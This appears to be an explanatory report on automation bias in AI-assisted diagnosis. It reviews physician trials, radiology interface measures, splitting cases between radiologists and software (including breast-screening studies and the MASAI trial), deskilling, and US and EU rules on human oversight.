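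Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers inserted serious errors into one group's advice and gave the other group error-free advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model and that the group with flawed advice scored significantly lower. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm. As in the sham AI experiment, the comparison was with correct advice rather than no advice, so the gap may overstate the harm.

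In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, saw an answer from Llama-4 Scout with links to medical sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

The physicians also judged whether the sources supported the model's answer. The table covers the 219 answers where either the physician or the model was right at first, but not both.

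| Physician's view of the sources | Accepted correct advice | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the model | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supported the model | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A source that seemed to support a wrong answer was therefore dangerous. But the physicians had good reason to give weight to sources, since the model was right on 92.9% of questions where most physicians found support and 65.8% of the others. On average, they followed the model too little. In the 144 cases with apparent support, their final answers were right 101 times (70%), but would have been right 121 times (84%) if they had always followed the model.

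The physicians rated the sources after seeing the model's answer, so some may have found a source convincing because they had already begun to agree with the answer. To measure how much the sources change decisions, researchers would have to randomly show the same advice with or without them.

### Interface measures designed for text

Linking each sentence of a draft to the part of the image it describes can make the draft easier to check. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*, built ARIVE, a model that shows which regions it examined and what it concluded about each before writing a chest X-ray report. One radiologist reviewed 100 of its reports and identified errors in 8 without these steps and in 11 with them. Median review time rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds. The extra 18 seconds would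 use up more than half of the 29 seconds that drafts saved in the hospital study. This is only a first indication, because the study had one reviewer and the difference was three reports.

A simpler version sends readers back to the image without a heat map or box. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), 56 clinically trained participants looked for fluid around the lungs on 24 chest X-rays, with prepared advice that was wrong on six. Some could open a card that named the region to check and the signs to look for. When the advice was wrong, people with the card looked back and forth between the advice and the image more often, and looked at the image for longer. Designers want this behaviour, though looking more doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis.

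Another measure is to mark doubtful text. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained to use AI. The trial's entry on ClinicalTrialsFinder, under the same title, lists at least ten hours of training as a requirement for taking part. The physicians worked on six cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a score based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

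The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could have produced the gain. Other models may also be better at spotting errors a researcher has planted than errors they would have made themselves. If all the models miss the same error, the traffic light could be green when the advice is wrong.

Developers have built tools that score individual sentences in draft radiology reports, but tests with people editing the drafts are lacking. *CogRad* (2026) gives each sentence a confidence score between 0 and 1 and triggers a rewrite if any score is below 0.5. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) describes an automatic check of whether evidence supports a single statement. Two radiologists judged examples to test the method, but this didn't measure whether it helps them correct a report. Neither approach can flag a finding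 that the model left out of the draft.

A language model can also proofread the final text. In the study by Shen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 caught 84.4% of the planted errors after seeing six example reports. On 800 real reports it found 117 true errors, but 43.5% of its alerts (about 90) were false. The model can catch a left-right mix-up or a finding missing from the summary, but not a nodule that the report never mentions, because it checks only the text, not the scan.

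Radiologists could be asked to write their own impression before the draft appears, which is a form of cognitive forcing. This addresses omissions more directly because they search the scan first, but it would probably take back some of the time that drafts save. The Korean readers, the doctors who used GPT-4.1 and the dermatology physicians all answered before seeing the AI's text, but none of those studies compared this with seeing the text first, and no study of draft reports seems to have done so either.

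Hospitals can also save every AI draft with the signed report, as Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues did. Comparing the two shows which sentences radiologists delete or add, and so which of the model's errors they catch. A draft signed unchanged is as hard to interpret as an accepted alert, so hospitals would again need experts to re-read a random sample of the scans.

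## Dividing cases between people and software

A hospital can avoid having to combine a radiologist's judgement with a program's by giving each scan, or each step of the work, to only one of them. Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued for this in a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. Their reason, quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, is that merging the two efforts "can lead to issues like automation neglect and automation bias".

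### Three ways to separate the roles

RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* summarises the three models the editorial proposes. The following case shows how they differ. A 58-year-old woman becomes short of breath ten days after a knee operation. Her doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism (PE) and orders a CT pulmonary angiogram (CTPA).

In the AI-first model, a program summarizes a patient's health record for the radiologist, who then interprets the images without AI. The radiologist still relies on software for the patient's history, though not for the diagnosis. For example, the summary might mention an operation and a small lung nodule on an earlier scan but leave out a clot from two years ago. The radiologist may then mistake the scar that clot left in the artery for a new clot.

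In the doctor-first model, the radiologist reads the scan and finds a clot in the right lung and a nodule. The program turns her findings into a report and recommends a follow-up scan for the nodule. If the report puts the clot in the left lung, she has a good chance of noticing, because she has just seen it on the right. But she still has to proofread, and the residents who checked emergency reports for planted errors caught only about half of them.

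In the case allocation model, the program scores each scan before anyone opens it. It handles the clearest cases alone, leaves some to radiologists, and shares the rest with them. For example, if a woman being checked for a clot moves during her scan and the images are blurred, the program sends them to a radiologist. If the program were confident that there was no clot, nobody would look at the images.

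The first two models avoid automation bias about the diagnosis only if the program does not analyse the images. One of Rajpurkar's examples of the AI-first model is a trauma centre where AI reviews chest X-rays overnight. If a radiologist reads the same X-rays in the morning while seeing the AI's findings, that is joint reading again. The editorial argues for these models without testing them, and calls for pilot programmes to measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes.

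The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* supports separate roles because people and AI make only some of the same mistakes. But this is also the best reason for joint reading, since each could correct the other. Partial overlap favours separation only if radiologists are bad at telling whether they or the AI are right.

### The allocation rule

To decide who should read a case, a hospital can compare the expected cost of each option. For a mammogram with a probability p of cancer, that cost is:

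expected cost = p × (chance of missing the cancer) × (harm of a miss) + (1 − p) × (chance of a false recall) × (harm of a false recall) + cost of reading time

The software should decide alone when its expected error cost is lower than the radiologist's expected error cost plus the cost of her time.

In an invented example, a missed cancer does as much harm as 50 false recalls, and each reading by a radiologist counts as 0.05 of a false recall. Working alone, the radiologist misses 15% of cancers and recalls 3% of healthy women. With AI, she misses 14% and recalls 5% if she combines the evidence poorly, or misses 10% and recalls 3% if she combines it well. The software either calls a mammogram normal or recalls the woman, whichever has the lower expected harm.

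| Who decides | Expected cost at a 0.1% probability of cancer | Expected cost at a 2% probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Radiologist alone | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Radiologist with AI, combining poorly | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Radiologist with AI, combining well | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The software should clear the first mammogram without a radiologist. The second should go to a radiologist, who should see the AI's output only if she can combine it well with her own reading.

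The radiologist is slightly more accurate than the software even on the first mammogram. Her expected errors cost 0.04 and the software's cost 0.05, so the case for letting the software read it alone depends on the cost of her time. With these figures, the software should clear a mammogram alone when the probability of cancer is below about 0.2%. A hospital that values its radiologists' time less should set a lower limit.

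Agarwal and colleagues applied this kind of comparison to the readings in their chest X-ray experiment and found that few cases were best sent to a radiologist with AI, unless radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly. Two papers from 2026 use data from the same experiment. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* tests three options for each of 648 patient-finding combinations: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's output. The test assigns the same fixed cost to each use of a radiologist, which is a simplification because AI output can make a reading faster or slower. It also leaves out the patient's clinical history, which a radiologist could use and this AI could not.

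*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models when a person should hand a task to AI and how carefully to check the result. Before applying the model to radiologists, the researchers dropped the 4.9% of cases in which a radiologist seemed to overrule a correct AI output, assuming these were errors in the data. But overruling correct output is what automation neglect looks like, so leaving out these cases makes radiologists with AI, and therefore joint reading, seem better than they are.

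The rule is hard to apply because the hospital needs a calibrated probability for every scan and must know how accurate its radiologists are on scans with a given probability, which may differ from their average accuracy. If the scans that are hard for the software are also hard for people, sending those scans to a radiologist helps less than the rule implies.

### Letting the AI read only when it is certain

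Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University tested dividing cases between radiologists and software on Dutch breast-screening records, as RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes. The records covered 41,469 exams from 15,522 women, taken between 2003 and 2018. Two radiologists had read each exam at the time. The team used exams from half of the women to set the thresholds and exams from the other half to test those thresholds.

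The AI gave each exam a probability of cancer and a measure of its own uncertainty. The measure that worked best was entropy, calculated from the average score of the most suspicious region. For a probability p, entropy is:

entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The uncertainty is 1 when p is 50%, about 0.47 when p is 10% or 90%, and close to 0 when p is near 0% or 100%. If the uncertainty was low, the AI alone decided whether to recall the woman. If it was high, two radiologists read the exam as usual.

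| | Two radiologists read every exam | Hybrid strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of exams that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 exams | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 exams | 6.7 | 6.6 |

Radiologists would have read 38% fewer exams with almost no change in the results. (The 332 screen-detected cancers in the whole dataset work out to 8.0 per 1,000 exams. The press release doesn't explain why the rates in the table are lower.) The AI would have missed one cancer that the radiologists had found, an early one in a 52-year-old woman. The first radiologist had also seen nothing suspicious on that mammogram.

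The uncertainty measure picked out the exams that the AI read well. Given a woman with cancer and one without, the AI gave the woman with cancer a higher score 96% of the time among certain exams and 87% among uncertain ones. Its sensitivity on the certain exams was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for the two radiologists. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain score, so they would benefit least from the time saved but would still have two human readers.

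The researchers simulated the strategy on old records, so no radiologist worked with the reduced list. No one had followed up the women whom only the AI would have recalled. A slow-growing cancer in one of them could have gone undetected, making the AI's recall look like a false alarm.

The AI alone would have made 19% of the recall decisions, and Verboom noted that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. She suggested that radiologists could also review the AI's recalls. This would add little work, since 19% of 23.6 recalls per 1,000 is about 4.5 extra exams, compared with the 381 that the AI takes off the list. The study's other suggestion, which AJMC quotes, is to let the AI decide alone only when it is certain that the risk is low.

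The number of readings saved depends on the screening programme. In the Netherlands, every exam the AI takes over saves two readings. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the numbers would differ in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. There, the AI would usually replace the only reader.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI, the Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening, tested a more cautious division of labour in real patients. According to Lund University, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious findings for them. A radiologist therefore read every exam, and the AI replaced most of the second readings. In the trial's interim results, screen readings fell by 44%.

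Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on interval cancers, which appear after a normal screening result and before the next round. These matter because they include the cancers that screening missed. According to HealthDay (2026), there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, so its sensitivity was about 81% with AI and 74% without.

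ecancer describes the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. That is too strong, because the rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse, and it did. This is still far better evidence than a simulation, because radiologists knew which exams they were reading alone and could have become careless or overcautious.

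MASAI can't show whether the allocation or the marks caused the increase in cancers found. One radiologist reading a low-risk exam would be unlikely to find more than two would, so the increase probably came largely from the marks, along with the extra attention radiologists give to exams with high risk scores. If so, the trial is evidence for combining joint reading with allocation, but provides little evidence about letting software read alone.

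*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* uses a cost model, in which AI with a radiologist had the best balance of benefit, cost and practicality. AI alone might detect more cancers, but at a higher cost and with more work for the hospitals that see the recalled women. The results depend on the accuracy assumed for each option, so they can't show which is more accurate.

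### Why emergency scans are different

Cancer is rare at screening, so even a program that cleared every mammogram could miss only six or seven cancers per 1,000 women. Clots are much more common on CTPA. At a prevalence of 15%, Aidoc's PE software at its default setting leaves about eight clots unflagged per 1,000 scans. If it cleared every unflagged scan without a radiologist, it would miss more clots than there are cancers among 1,000 screened women. A hospital could set a much stricter threshold for clearing scans, but the software would then clear fewer.

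A missed clot also causes harm sooner than a missed cancer. A woman whose cancer is missed at screening may later notice a lump or have the cancer found at the next round, usually with fewer treatment options. A patient with a missed large vessel occlusion (LVO) may have only hours to get effective treatment. The FDA warned in 2022 that LVO software can't rule out an occlusion.

Software that rules out one condition on an emergency scan saves little reading time. A CTPA that shows no clot may show pneumonia, a collapsed lung or a tear in the aorta, any of which could explain the patient's breathlessness. The radiologist has to look for all of them, so she has to open the scan even when the PE software finds no clot. Mammography is unusual because one question, whether the woman might have breast cancer, covers nearly all of the reader's task.

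Most emergency departments also have no second reader to spare. In MASAI, when a cancer was mistakenly scored as low-risk, one radiologist still read the mammogram and could find it. At the hospitals that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, radiologists diagnosed PE on about 3% of the scans that the software had not flagged. If the software read those scans alone, no radiologist would catch the cases it missed.

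For these emergencies, dividing the steps makes more sense than dividing the cases. Software can order the queue, collect the patient's history or measure a bleed, and a radiologist can make the diagnosis. One hospital used a form of role separation when it reordered head CTs without telling the radiologists, so the new order couldn't sway their reading.

### Errors that nobody checks

When software reads scans alone, no radiologist can catch its mistakes before they affect the patient. Automation bias makes a radiologist's second look less valuable than it seems, but Northwell's radiologists still found 483 clots on scans the software had not flagged. A faulty update or a new scanner could also affect every exam the program reads until somebody notices, whereas a tired radiologist makes mistakes for an evening.

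Hospitals can look for such errors by having experts re-read a random sample of cleared scans. If the experts find no misses in n scans, the true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 cleared scans contains a missed cancer, they would have to re-read about 3,000 without finding any. They would still overlook some cancers that are hard for people to see, so a screening programme also has to count interval cancers among the women the software cleared.

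Findings outside the software's task are harder to handle. A PE program can correctly rule out a clot and still clear a scan that shows a tumour. Broader software may eventually cover more of these findings, but rare diseases provide few examples for training or testing it. Rajpurkar told RSNA that the "inflection point" would come when AI could competently handle the range of tasks a senior resident does, and that "we're not there yet". Until then, it is safest to let software read alone only where the scan has one narrow purpose.

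### Fading skills and a harder list

Radiologists who read fewer scans, or who always read with AI, may lose some of their skill. No study seems to have measured this in radiologists over months of use. The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel through a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 examinations that experienced doctors at four Polish centres carried out without AI. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

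A drop of six percentage points is large for such a short time. However, the doctors did not choose at random which patients to examine with AI, so the later unaided group may have included fewer people with growths. The doctors were also busier after AI arrived. The study is a good reason to measure radiologists' unaided accuracy regularly, but it doesn't show how much of the drop was due to lost skill.

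The Polish study is also stronger evidence against joint reading than against case allocation. Its doctors had been using AI during the procedure, which may have made them less attentive without it. Under case allocation, radiologists still read many scans unaided. They would lose practice mainly on the scans that software clears, which trainees need to learn what normal looks like. A teaching hospital could give residents some of the cleared scans to read, or train them with the doctor-first model, as RSNA suggests.

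The scans left to radiologists would take longer to read on average. If software took over the 40% of exams that need 20 seconds each and left the 60% that need 45 seconds, radiologists would read 40% fewer exams but save only 23% of their reading time. Verboom therefore called for a prospective trial to measure how much reading time her strategy saves. A full day of difficult scans could also be more tiring, and managers who set quotas by the number of exams would have to lower those quotas.

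A harder list probably helps readers find cancers if the software has removed only normal exams. Cancer is then more common among the rest, and readers miss a smaller share of cancers when they see them more often. Verboom's strategy would not have had this effect, because the AI also took over the clearest cancers. There were 8.6 cancers per 1,000 uncertain exams, compared with 9.8 per 1,000 certain ones.

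### What US rules allow

The US rules for triage, marking and characterising software leave the diagnosis to a clinician, so a company that wanted its program to read scans alone would need supporting evidence and FDA authorisation for that use. The FDA does not rule this out in principle, and in 2018 it authorised a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist interpreting the images. But it doesn't appear to have issued a separate policy on autonomous reading in radiology.

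In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that, among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and clinicians must be able to review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The FDA's current guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is not legally binding. The agency issued it on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from 6 January, which had replaced one from 2022.

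The FDA's new guidance changes little for software that reads scans, since any function that analyses medical images to recommend a diagnosis remains under the agency's oversight (ACR, 2026). The guidance may be less restrictive for language models. Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, reports that Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute identified two uses for which the FDA had reversed its 2022 position. A program that summarises a patient's record before the reading might therefore fall outside device regulation if it meets all the conditions, but a program that clears scans on its own could not.

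### The EU's oversight duty and its dates

The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that lawmakers have confirmed AI-enabled medical devices in that class. Article 14 requires makers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on it, which the article calls "automation bias". The article doesn't mention the opposite error, automation neglect.

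Awareness may not be enough, since the physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still did worse when the advice they saw contained planted errors. A maker could serve the article's purpose better by showing a tool's local error rate or changing when its output appears than by adding a warning to the manual.

The article calls for oversight in proportion to the system's risk and autonomy, but doesn't explicitly require a radiologist to read every scan. For a program that clears normal mammograms, regulators might accept a team that audits samples and can switch the program off. Or they might decide that only a person looking at each exam can catch an error in time.

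None of this applies to radiology software yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI in regulated products, which include medical devices (Morgan Lewis, 2026). The delay comes from an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, 2026). Until August 2028, the EU's medical device rules govern these products, including the few certified to report some scans without a doctor.

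Makers of radiology software may never have to meet the EU AI Act's duty to design for automation bias. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting AI medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, though the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* notes that the Commission could still add specific requirements later. The European Parliament's health committee has proposed revisions that largely keep the Commission's wider plan, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. If the exemption becomes law before August 2028, these companies will have to design for automation bias only where the medical device rules or their hospital customers require it.
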